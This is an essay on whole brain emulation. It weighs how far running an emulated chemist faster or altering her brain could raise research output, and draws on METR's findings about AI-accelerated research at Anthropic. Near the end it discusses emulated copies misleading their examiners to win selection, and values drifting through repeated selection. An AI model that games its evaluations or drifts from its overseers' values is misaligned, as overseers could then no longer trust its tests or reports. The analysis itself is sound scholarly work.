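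Isolation would affect her much sooner. A chemist at 1,000 times human speed waits 2.7 subjective years if a colleague at human speed answers her email the next day. She can slow down to talk, unlike the people sealed in the time chamber, but for an hour's meeting at human speed she gives up six weeks of subjective time that she could have spent working. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* describes how researchers who can't talk to outsiders make small mistakes that turn out to be fatal, or reinvent something that is standard in another field. People are also worse at criticising their own ideas than other people's.

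Giving her colleagues at the same speed would help, but at $40 million an hour each on today's chips, a laboratory of 100 would cost $4 billion an hour. The whole group could also lose touch with people outside. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, quoted in *Hutter on Singularity*, expects a sped-up society to change so quickly that outsiders soon can't follow its affairs, and that intelligent interaction between the two then becomes impossible. For every month outside, 83 years would pass inside. The group's members might still be doing excellent chemistry, but the people at normal speed who run the real laboratories would struggle to judge which of their ideas to test.

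The supply of new facts also limits her. If ten papers relevant to her work appear each day and each takes her an hour of subjective time to read, she finishes them in 36 seconds of real time. For the rest of the day she can only rework what she already knows. That may keep her productive for years, since old data often contain more than anyone has extracted from them, but each year is likely to yield less than the one before.

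### Evidence from AI research

Nobody can observe a fast emulated researcher, but AI companies now do research with systems that are faster than people at much of the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

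Individual employees reported far larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If people really worked 12 times faster on part of the research and the research overall went twice as fast, the formula for partial speed-up implies that AI was speeding up about 55% of the work. Infinitely fast help with that share would make the research overall only 2.2 times as fast, and doubling the individual gain from 6 to 12 would have raised the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.

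Those sums shouldn't carry much weight, because METR treated the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence. It came from informal polls on Slack, and one person's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for a company. But other sources show the same kind of gap. METR (2026) surveyed people in May about their use of AI tools, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

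The amount of code is another clue. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that standard economic models then imply each researcher's total output had more than doubled, if the new code was as good as the old. A commenter on Kwa's post notes that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every line needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise therefore means that people found ways to use extra code in place of other work, or that much of the extra code was less valuable. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

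Faster research hasn't clearly become self-sustaining either. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in computing or staff if each one-unit rise in a model's capability score made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure was 9%, and rising. In November METR reported finding no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

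In some ways, this evidence understates what emulations could achieve. METR heard that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers and not yet working on its own, so people still chose the projects and judged the results at human speed. An emulated researcher would do those parts faster too, so more of the thinking would be sped up than with today's assistants.

In other ways the evidence is too optimistic. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, where gains come most readily. Chemistry and medicine depend more on physical work, and their results are harder to check. An emulated AI researcher running at ten times human speed would also take up about 200,000 of today's chips, which could otherwise run experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that a shortage of computing for experiments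 could hold back AI progress if research labour can't replace it, and emulations would make that shortage worse.

Faster emulations would also add less if they came after advanced AI, because AI would already have sped up much of the thinking. If AI did the thinking in the chemist's 100-day project 100 times faster than a person, the project would take 10.9 days, 10 of them for reactions. An emulation of unlimited speed could save at most the other 0.9 days.

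## Which changes could make an emulated mind think better?

Running the chemist faster would only get her sooner to ideas she could have had anyway. To give her better ideas, her operators would have to improve her thinking. The easiest way is to start her every day from a well-rested state, which takes no knowledge of neuroscience. The hardest is to add new cortex, which nobody knows how to do. The simplest changes would probably work, but there is little direct evidence for the ambitious ones.

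### Why haven't people already evolved to think better?

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) proposed a test for any supposed improvement to human beings, which *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) later updated. The test is to ask why people haven't already evolved to have the change if it would be so beneficial. Without a good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer.

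An emulation would be free of some limits that constrained the evolution of human brains. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it uses 60%. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. For our ancestors, a bigger or busier brain meant finding more food and surviving riskier births. An emulation has no skull or birth canal and needs no food. It does need electricity, and at today's efficiency it would use far more energy than a brain does, but an emulated chemist, for example, could earn enough to pay for it if they were productive enough.

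Another possible reason a useful change hasn't evolved is that evolution couldn't have produced it. For example, no animal has grown a silicon chip. This explanation only works if evolution had no other way to get the same effect. It explains why nobody can multiply twenty-digit numbers instantly, but not why people are bad at remembering names, since ordinary neurons could presumably do that better. Evolution is also slow. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, so some small improvements may be missing because there hasn't been enough time.

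The remaining answer is that evolution did not select brains for everything people want from them. Our ancestors had to notice predators at the edge of their vision, and seldom had to concentrate on one page for hours. An emulated chemist doesn't need to watch for predators, so she might gladly trade some of that alertness for better concentration. Her operators' aims can also differ from hers, and a change that makes her more useful to them may be bad for her.

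Bostrom and colleagues had living people in mind, but the test also works for emulations. It only helps rule out bad ideas. A change that passes could be beneficial, but someone still has to find a way to make it.

### Rest, pain and illness

The operators could save the chemist's state at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep and start a copy from that state for each new job. This doesn't change the model, so nobody needs to understand how it works. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thinks this method might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. People's productivity varies greatly with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and they do no work while asleep.

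If the chemist normally works eight hours in every 24, copies that are always fresh could do three times as much work with the same computing power. If she also works one and a half times as well in her best hour as in an average one, the gain would be 4.5-fold. Both assumptions are illustrative.

The drawback is that each copy's memories are lost when it ends. For longer projects, Shulman suggests saving a new state once she has read the background, then giving copies of that state short pieces of the work. This works well for tasks that can be divided, such as checking calculations or reviewing papers. It works much less well for a year spent slowly changing her mind about a reaction, because she has to carry that learning forward, and sleep seems to help the brain keep what it learns.

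The next step would be to remove tiredness from the model by holding the relevant chemistry at its rested values. The operators would need to know which variables make the emulated person tired and which store what she learned that day, and the two may overlap. On one leading theory, synapses grow stronger over a day of learning and sleep scales them back down, so a crude reset could erase the day's work. Bostrom and colleagues are similarly wary of reducing sleep because it has poorly understood functions besides saving energy.

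*Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports that repeated doses of modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that keeps people awake, did not prevent thinking from getting worse in people deprived of sleep for a long period. If a simple emulation left out the chemicals that build up during waking hours, the emulated chemist might never feel sleepy, and nobody would know whether she was also missing something that sleep does.

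Pain and illness are easier to deal with when they start in the body. Operators control the simulated body, so they can stop it from sending pain signals or catching colds. But chronic pain can persist in the brain, and removing it there would require changing the brain model.

Sotala suggests editing out boredom as well, though boredom probably helps people abandon unproductive work. Sotala also warns that an emulation able to edit its own feelings might relieve its grief by giving itself the delusion that its dead friends were alive, and then not want to undo the change.

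### Drugs without a body

Stimulants act on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline that change how large groups of neurons respond to their other inputs. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) blocks a protein that clears dopamine away. If the emulation tracked dopamine, its operators could imitate the drug by making simulated dopamine linger. They would not have to worry about straining the heart or how the liver processes the drug. They could also limit the change to one brain region, set the dose exactly and stop it within a single time step of the simulation.

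Simulating a drug's effects on an emulated brain would remove the bodily side effects, but not the mental ones. The operators would need to know what the drug does to each type of receptor or transporter, but not how those effects change thought. Pharmacologists understand methylphenidate fairly well at this level and modafinil much less well. Many simple brain models leave out neuromodulators, so the operators would first need a more detailed model.

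Drugs meant to improve thinking have had modest effects in living people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo in people who weren't short of sleep. The effects below are in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.

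| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), resisting impulses (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating what is held in memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None found | None |

An effect size of 0.21 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. That may overstate the benefit to a research chemist, because most of the tests measure simple abilities, such as reacting quickly or recalling a list, while her work depends on combining many abilities over months.

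*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem, in which people pick the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Careless searching works badly on these problems because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of items. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 solved them after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. Each person took all four, in separate sessions at least a week apart, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which.

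The drugs made people put in more effort but search less effectively. On methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. On dextroamphetamine, they moved items in and out of the knapsack about seven more times per attempt. But each move added less value, and the final knapsacks were worth slightly less. The chance of finding the best answer, about 50%, did not change significantly. Their first full knapsack was also more random, which suggests they had become less systematic.

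People who gained the most from each move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers rose. If that holds generally, it is a problem for enhancing emulations, because operators would mostly scan people who are already very good at their work. The trial was small, and each person made only 16 attempts per session, so the evidence for the average drop in quality is stronger than the evidence for the reversal between strong and weak performers.

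Brain scans offer a possible explanation. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, found that stimulants changed activity in networks linked to wakefulness and reward, but not in attention networks. They scanned nearly 5,800 children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 took stimulants, according to NIH's *ADHD medications stimulate alertness, motivation*. The children who took stimulants performed better only if they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or were short of sleep, Sleep Review reports. Because doctors had prescribed the drugs, the children who took them may have differed from the others in other ways, but a separate experiment with five healthy adults gave similar scan results.

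If stimulants mostly make people feel awake and motivated, the chemist's operators would gain little from imitating them, because they can already start her from a rested and motivated state without changing the model. Other comparisons in people fit this. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (2025) found that the drug did not raise exam scores, and *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review, concludes that drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

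A change meant to improve one mental ability can also affect a trait like honesty. In the double-blind trial in *Beyond attention* (2026), 151 people took either a placebo or one of two drugs used to improve concentration, methylphenidate and atomoxetine. They then rolled a die and could misreport the result to earn more money. Those on methylphenidate were less dishonest than those on the placebo.

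Testing on copies would make it much easier to find better "drugs". A computer can repeat a computation exactly, which *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists as an advantage, so any difference between a tweaked copy and an untouched one would come from the tweak. A drug trial can't isolate the effect as well, because people change between tests.

They could also try combinations that no pill can produce, such as more dopamine in one brain region and less in its neighbour. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to improve it. Some improvements might depend on quirks of one person's brain, so a setting that helps the chemist might do nothing for a physicist.

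### Youthful plasticity

Children learn some things better than adults. A child who moves abroad usually ends up with a native accent, and an adult rarely does. This is partly because young brains change their connections more readily. The operators might try to restore that flexibility by increasing how much each synapse changes when the chemist learns something, perhaps only in certain regions and for a limited time.

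The obvious cost is forgetting. Suppose each new experience moves a synapse's strength a small fraction η of the way towards a new value. After n further experiences, the share of the old strength that remains is

(1 − η)^n

Half the old strength is gone after about 69 experiences at η = 0.01, and after about 34 at η = 0.02. Real synapses have ways of protecting important memories, so the chemist wouldn't forget her degree in a week. But a brain that learns faster still overwrites faster unless something else protects what it already knows.

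This probably explains why plasticity declines with age. An ancestor who had learned to hunt, speak and recognise the local plants gained more from keeping those skills than from being able to replace them. But the emulated chemist may need to master several new fields if she lives for centuries of subjective time, and her operators can keep a backup of everything she used to know. So the change passes the evolutionary test fairly well.

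There is much less evidence that extra plasticity would work. Nobody has a treatment that gives adults a child's general ability to learn. Children also differ from adults in ways besides plasticity, including having years to practise and teachers who expect little of them. Extra plasticity might help the chemist hear the sounds of a new language without improving her grasp of quantum chemistry.

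Adjusting how easily synapses strengthen would take far more understanding than imitating a drug. The operators would need to know the rules by which each kind of synapse changes, which are among the biggest gaps in today's brain models. They would also need to know how the brain keeps its activity stable while it learns. If excitatory synapses strengthened too easily, activity could spread out of control, as it does in an epileptic seizure.

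### Shorter delays between brain areas

In an emulation, the time a spike takes to travel from one brain area to another is a number stored with the connection, and the operators could easily halve all these numbers. Signals between neurons would then arrive sooner while the neurons themselves kept their normal pace, whereas running the whole model faster speeds up both.

Shortening the signal delays between distant brain areas could let them combine information sooner, but the gain is limited because neurons also take time to respond. Suppose a thought requires ten round trips between the front and back of the brain, with a 10-millisecond delay each way and 20 milliseconds for the neurons at each end to react. The ten trips take 600 milliseconds. Halving the delays cuts that to 500, and removing them cuts it to 400, so the thought can be at most 1.5 times faster. Running the whole emulation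 1.5 times faster would save as much time without changing how the emulated person thinks.

Shortening the signal delays between brain areas would be worthwhile only if it improved the thinking itself. It might, for example, let more areas contribute to a decision before the first signals fade. Limited space in the skull is a good reason why evolution hasn't done this, since faster nerve fibres need to be thicker or better insulated. An emulation doesn't have that constraint.

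Evidence from living brains covers only the effects of slower signals. Diseases that damage the insulation around nerve fibres, such as multiple sclerosis, slow signals down and can impair thinking, but that doesn't show that signals faster than normal would improve it.

Shortening the delays between neurons could also disrupt learning. Many synapses get stronger if the incoming spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. Suppose a spike normally arrives 3 milliseconds after the neuron fires, which weakens the synapse. If the operators cut the delay by 5 milliseconds, the spike arrives 2 milliseconds before the neuron fires, and the synapse strengthens instead. With changes like this across trillions of synapses, the chemist might think normally on the first day, but her emulated brain might gradually rewire.

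Operators who shortened the signal delays between neurons would need to know which connections depend on exact timing. Some do, such as the circuits that locate a sound from the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. Shorter delays would also make a fast emulation harder to run, because distant groups of chips would have to exchange spikes more often.

### More neurons

Adding neurons may be the most intuitive way to try to make an emulated mind smarter. People with bigger brains do tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined brain scans from 194 samples, more than 26,000 people in total, and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the differences in IQ between people.

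Earlier estimates were often higher. Meta-analyses found 0.33 in 2005, 0.24 in 2015 and 0.31 in 2017, and the 2017 paper argued that the true figure for the best tests was about 0.40. In 2022, Pietschnig and colleagues ran the analysis under many reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, mostly in the 0.20s. Studies with better intelligence tests tend to find stronger links, as *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* also notes. But the figure Bostrom and colleagues cite, about 0.4, is higher than any of the 2022 estimates.

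IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a correlation of 0.24 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than the norm would score about 3.6 points higher on average. In adults, one standard deviation in brain volume is very roughly a tenth of the total. If the extra volume caused the higher score, enlarging the chemist's brain by a tenth might raise her IQ by 3 or 4 points. It would take about 2,000 more of today's AI chips and add about $35 million to the cost of a subjective year. The same money could instead run her about a tenth faster.

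The correlation between brain size and test scores may not be causal, since good childhood nutrition or particular genes could increase both. People with large brains also grew them before birth and in early childhood, and their neurons formed connections as they learned. Adding neurons to an adult emulation would be a completely different process, so we can infer little from the correlation about whether it would work.

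If the operators connected the new neurons at random, the neurons would mostly add noise. A more careful method would be to duplicate existing neurons, giving each copy the same inputs as its original and halving the strength of both neurons' outgoing connections. The neurons downstream would then receive the same total signal as before, so the chemist should behave almost exactly as she did. With small random differences between the copy and the original, learning might gradually give them different functions.

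That would take a lot of subjective time and accurate learning rules, and it might only duplicate what she already had. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind pursue more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. This would be very valuable to a chemist, but nobody knows which neurons to copy to achieve it.

### Software memory and tools

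People already improve their thinking with notebooks, calculators and search engines. An emulated chemist could use these through a screen in her simulated office, along with AI systems and a searchable recording of everything she had seen or heard. Her operators wouldn't need to change or understand her brain.

Connecting software directly to her neurons would be much harder. To give her a built-in calculator, the operators would have to detect when she intends to multiply, work out how her brain represents the two numbers, and return the answer as spikes that she experiences as knowing it. The first two steps need a theory of how she represents numbers. The last step might need less theory, because brains can learn to use strange inputs. People with cochlear implants learn to understand speech from a device that stimulates the hearing nerve through at most a couple of dozen electrodes.

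It isn't clear how much the direct connection would add. Typing a calculation takes a few seconds, so a built-in calculator would mainly help someone who needs thousands of small answers a day. The connection also wouldn't shorten a fast emulation's wait for slow software.

Sotala describes a more ambitious addition, a proposed "codic cortex". This new brain region would let a mind perceive computer code the way the visual cortex lets it perceive objects. Just as a person sees a blue cup as blue under yellow or red light, someone with a codic cortex would see that two programs written in different ways do the same thing. The region would easily pass the evolutionary test, since our ancestors had no code to read. But its designers would need to understand how the visual cortex works well enough to build another one for code, and then make the rest of the brain use it. If they understood brains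 that well, they might be able to build a capable AI without copying anyone's brain.

### When every part is tuned to the others

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that upgrading parts of an emulated brain is much more dangerous than it looks, because each part evolved to work with the others as they are. Improving one region puts every region connected to it in an environment it never adapted to. A safe upgrade might mean adjusting five other parts that depend on the first, and then twenty more that depend on those.

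Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which part of chromosome 7 is missing. The rear of the cortex is smaller than usual, but the frontal lobes are largely normal in size. Children with the condition are extremely sociable and lack the usual wariness of strangers. They often speak early and in complex sentences, but may never learn basic arithmetic. Drawing on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, he suggests that the frontal lobes have too much influence because the regions that normally balance them are undersized. If so, enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes could cause similar problems.

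Williams syndrome isn't a clean test of the idea, because the missing stretch of chromosome contains many genes, which affect the heart and other organs as well as the brain. The balance between brain regions may therefore not explain the symptoms. Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* describes research by Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues, who found that human frontal lobes are about as large as one would expect in a primate with a brain our size. This casts doubt on the argument that bigger frontal lobes would help because they made humans clever.

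Yudkowsky's point about chemistry is harder to dismiss. Drugs, a tumour or lack of sleep can cause psychosis, and the chemical imbalances that researchers suspect are behind it are so subtle that they have been hard to identify. Operators who adjusted an emulation's neuromodulators would be changing this kind of balance.

But brains can also cope with some enormous changes. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy, and many of those children go on to walk, talk and attend school. Healthy adults' brains also vary quite a lot in size, and differ in dopamine levels and wiring, yet nearly all of these people can think, so the parts of a brain can't need to match exactly.

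But surviving damage is easier than improving. The children's brains reorganise as they grow, and they usually end up somewhat worse than intact brains. The tuning argument is weakest for changes within the range found among healthy people, such as slightly more dopamine or a slightly larger region, and strongest for changes that no living brain has had, such as halved delays or a new sense. Even settings that are each within the normal range could form a combination that no healthy person has.

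Natural variation therefore gives the operators a rough guide to where they can experiment without a full theory of the brain. Outside that range they would have to rely on tests, and Yudkowsky notes that some forms of madness might take a long time to appear. After several subjective years, a copy that passed a week of exams could still break down or slowly stop caring about what the original chemist cared about.

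## How far could enhancement go, and what would it do to the person?

The chemist's operators could try thousands of changes on copies of her and keep whichever worked best, without knowing why it worked. The main dispute about enhanced emulations is how far this could take her. Hanson expects an early burst of modest gains and then very little. Others think repeated copying, testing and selecting could raise intelligence past that of anyone who has ever lived. Either way, the search would probably damage most of the copies, and the one the operators kept might not care about the same things as the chemist.

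### Is a brain too tangled to improve?

Hanson thinks improving a brain would be like improving very old software. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list argument with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson (2016) called the brain "spaghetti object code". Object code is the low-level form of a program that a computer runs, without the readable text its programmers wrote. In spaghetti code, the parts depend on each other in no clear order. An engineer could copy and run dozens of old financial programs in this form, but would struggle to work out from them how to write a better one. Hanson adds that people often try to clean up old software, with only limited success.

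Smigrodzki replied that brains differ from such programs because they organise themselves. On this view, a few general principles, acting on similar tissue and a lifetime of experience, produce the detail, so an engineer would need to learn only the principles. The size of the human genome gives this some support, since it holds less than a gigabyte of information, millions of times less than the 5.4 petabytes that an emulation with plasticity needs. But the genome contains instructions for growing a brain, and an emulation copies the grown brain without those instructions.

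Smigrodzki also pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. Hanson answered that this one case doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software. He is right about that, since reading out an intended movement is much easier than improving the thought behind it.

Hanson assumes 1,000 useful tweaks when he estimates how far competition would push down wages. In *Variations* he expects the range of feasible tweaks to grow slowly after the first burst of exploration, and perhaps to add little value. The total gain depends on the size of each tweak. If each one raised the chemist's output by 0.1% and the effects multiplied, she would be 2.7 times as productive. At 0.01% each, she would gain about 10%. Hanson seems to expect modest gains, because in the book's *Introduction* he expects almost all emulations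 to stay near the range of human variation.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 and a live debate from 2011 in which Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky disagree about whether intelligence is a single thing that anyone could improve. Hanson compared intelligence to the thousands of little things that make New York a great city. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. If Hanson is right, making a chemist much smarter would take thousands of separate improvements, whereas on Yudkowsky's view a few changes to the right parts might help with everything she does.

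Yudkowsky's evidence is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees can't match one human. Hanson answered that the link between test scores could have more ordinary causes, such as people who are clever in one way tending to marry people who are clever in another. The chimpanzee comparison is harder to explain away, since it shows that large, general improvements exist and that evolution found them within a few million years. But evolution changed how brains grow, and nobody knows whether editing an adult brain could achieve anything similar.

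Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the shortcuts used to simplify an emulation could make it smarter. Hanson expected the first teams to cut the computation an emulation needs by several orders of magnitude, trying many simplifications and checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Yudkowsky objected that a technique able to cut the computation a thousandfold without driving the emulation mad could also make it smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed. His reply is fairly convincing. Operators can check a simplified emulation of a chemist by comparing her with the original, but to recognise a better chemist they need a test for abilities the original doesn't have.

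Yudkowsky thinks modifying a brain would be hard without superhuman intelligence, so he is closer to Hanson on enhancing emulations than people usually assume from their debate. The case for enhancing them by trial and error comes mostly from Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts.

### The case for trial and error

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon concedes that the brain looks a lot like spaghetti code but argues that "if evolution can try variations, so can we." Operators can also copy a version that works onto all their hardware at once, which evolution could not do.

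If human ancestors took about 5 million years to get from an ape's brain to ours, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would need 5,000 calendar years to live through as much time. To achieve a similar change sooner, their operators would have to search far more efficiently than evolution did. They could select much more strongly and guess which changes were worth trying.

Experiments on emulations might produce better guesses. Even if Hanson is right that nobody will understand brains well when emulations arrive, a working emulation would be a better research tool than any neuroscience has had. Researchers could record every neuron, run the same thought twice, or switch a region off and back on. Shulman raises this point in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, imagining emulated researchers who study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies.

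Hanson's own timeline makes his position harder to defend. He thinks the age of emulations might last only a year or two by the calendar, but several millennia for its inhabitants. For him to be right, neuroscience would have to stay stuck for several times as long as modern science has existed. In 2008 he conceded that an enormously wealthy society of emulations "may well be up to the task" of reorganising minds, so the disagreement is partly about how long that would take.

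Shulman describes the feedback with a short equation. Let s be the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h the amount of computing hardware, and e the effective number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Enhancement raises e, since one smarter researcher can count for several. If e doubles whenever s doubles, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it grow ten times as fast. If e more than doubles, growth keeps accelerating until it reaches a physical limit. If e less than doubles, each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the one before. Hanson expects this last case because he thinks "the easy wins will be grabbed first." Nobody has data on e for emulations, so the equation shows what the two sides would have to measure but can't settle who is right.

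### How much can the operators gain by picking the best?

Suppose the operators test a group of candidates whose abilities follow a bell curve and keep the top scorer. The table gives that candidate's average lead over the group in standard deviations. The third column assumes the test correlates only 0.5 with real ability, which means it accounts for a quarter of the variance between candidates. The costs use today's price of about $40,000 per hour of the chemist's subjective time.

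| Candidates | Lead with a perfect test | Lead with a 0.5 test | Cost of testing each for an hour | Cost of testing each for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | $400,000 | $3.5 billion |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | $4 million | $35 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | $40 million | $350 billion |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | $400 million | $3.5 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | $40 billion | $350 trillion |

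Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 adds 1.7 standard deviations of ability. Adding another 1.6 takes a thousand times as many candidates, or a million. If the test correlates only 0.5 with ability, the operators need almost 600 candidates to do as well as they would with 10 and a perfect test.

The value of these gains depends on what the candidates are. They could be different people who might be scanned. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, the best of 1,000 people would score about 49 points above average and the best of a million about 73. Hanson expects competition to produce something like this, with most emulations copied from the thousand humans best suited to the work, who would be about as able in their fields as Olympic medallists. Choosing whom to scan is probably the most reliable enhancement available, because it leaves the model of the brain unchanged. But it is limited to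 abilities that some living person already has, and to people willing to undergo a scan that destroys the brain.

The candidates could instead be saved states of one person. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a backup at least every five subjective minutes, which is 144 states in a 12-hour day. If the chemist's productivity varies from state to state with a standard deviation of 15%, the best of 1,000 states would be about 1.5 times as productive as her average one. Repeating the selection would add little, because a copy started from her best state will later have ordinary states, and the best of those would be about as productive as the one first selected.

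Teaching is more promising, because its results can build up. Shulman suggests training thousands of copies in different ways, then using the best performers as the template for the next generation of copies. For example, a thousand copies of a chemist could each learn quantum mechanics in a different way, and the one who understood it best could be copied to study the next subject. The other copies would still be healthy and would only have taken a less effective course. How far this could go depends on how much one adult brain can learn before it becomes inflexible.

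### Repeated rounds of changes

Changing the brain model itself could bring the largest gains, because each round of changes can start from the best version produced by the last. But the average change makes things worse, a problem the other methods avoid. Bostrom and Sandberg note that interventions in complex evolved systems that people understand poorly often fail or backfire.

Suppose that a random change lowers ability by m on average, with a spread of σ, and that the operators keep the best of N copies using a test with correlation r. If i(N) is the lead from the second column of the table, the expected gain per round is

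r × i(N) × σ − m

For illustration, suppose m is half a standard deviation of human ability and σ is 0.3. About 5% of changes would then help. With 1,000 copies and a perfect test, each round gains 0.47 standard deviations, so ten rounds gain 4.7, or about 70 IQ points. A single round with 10,000 copies uses the same total number of copies but gains only 0.66. This is why people who expect large gains from enhancement think in terms of many rounds.

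With a test that correlates 0.5 with ability, however, the same search gains nothing, because the harm done by the average change cancels out the benefit of selection. Even a million copies per round would gain only 0.23. The argument for step-by-step improvement therefore depends heavily on the quality of the test and on the values of m and σ, which nobody knows.

The bell curve may also be too optimistic. It implies that a few changes will always be very good, but a brain might have no single change that helps a lot. Yudkowsky makes this point about minds in general by saying that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly doesn't reach 90% of him. If an improvement needed three particular settings out of a thousand to change together, and changing only one or two of them did nothing, testing one change at a time would never find it, and the operators would have about 166 million combinations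 to search.

### Why good tests take so long

An hour-long exam can measure how quickly the chemist solves puzzles, but not whether she would notice, after months of failed reactions, that she had been asking the wrong question. To test that, the operators would have to give each copy a hard problem and wait to see how it handled it.

At 1,000 times human speed, ten rounds of five subjective years would take about 18 days in total, provided the chemist's problems were purely theoretical. Running 1,000 copies would cost $1.75 trillion a round at today's computing prices, so computing would have to get far cheaper before anyone could complete all ten rounds.

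Testing in stages would be cheaper. The operators could give all 1,000 copies an hour-long exam, the best 100 a week of work, and the best 10 a full year of work. This would cost about $4.2 billion, less than an eightieth of the cost of testing all 1,000 for a year. But the first exam would eliminate any copy whose improvement showed only over months, and such improvements may include the ones that matter most in research.

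Short tests can also favour the wrong traits. In the knapsack trial, people on stimulants worked harder but made worse choices, so a test that measured effort would have made the drugs look beneficial. Copies would also have reason to mislead their examiners if they knew that the winner would be copied and the rest stopped. A copy that was good at seeming clever would then do as well as one that was clever, and after several rounds the operators might have selected for skill at passing tests instead of intelligence.

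### What happens to her values

Suppose the changes that improve a copy's test score also tend, very slightly, to reduce her concern for other people. That could easily happen if a copy who cares less about her colleagues spends more time on the test. With a correlation of only −0.2, picking the highest scorer from 1,000 altered copies lowers her concern by about 0.65 standard deviations of the spread among those copies. Ten rounds of selection lower it by about 6.5 standard deviations.

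Her values would drift even if they were unrelated to her score. The winner's concern for others would be a random draw, and the next round would start from there. Over ten rounds, these random steps would typically shift her concern for others by about 3 standard deviations, up or down. The operators wouldn't have chosen this shift, and might not notice it if they tested only for ability.

It is unclear how large a change counts as one step, but the die-rolling trial suggests that even a drug meant to aid concentration can shift a trait like honesty. Salamon warns that once people start editing emulated brains, they "can become inhuman fast".

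The operators could test for values as well as ability. If they kept only the 100 copies whose values had moved least and then picked the cleverest, the gain per round in the earlier example would fall from 0.47 to 0.25. If they instead kept only copies that were in the half closest to her original values on each of five separate values, about 31 would remain and the gain would fall to about 0.12. Protecting her values would therefore reduce the improvement per round by about half in the first case and three quarters in the second.

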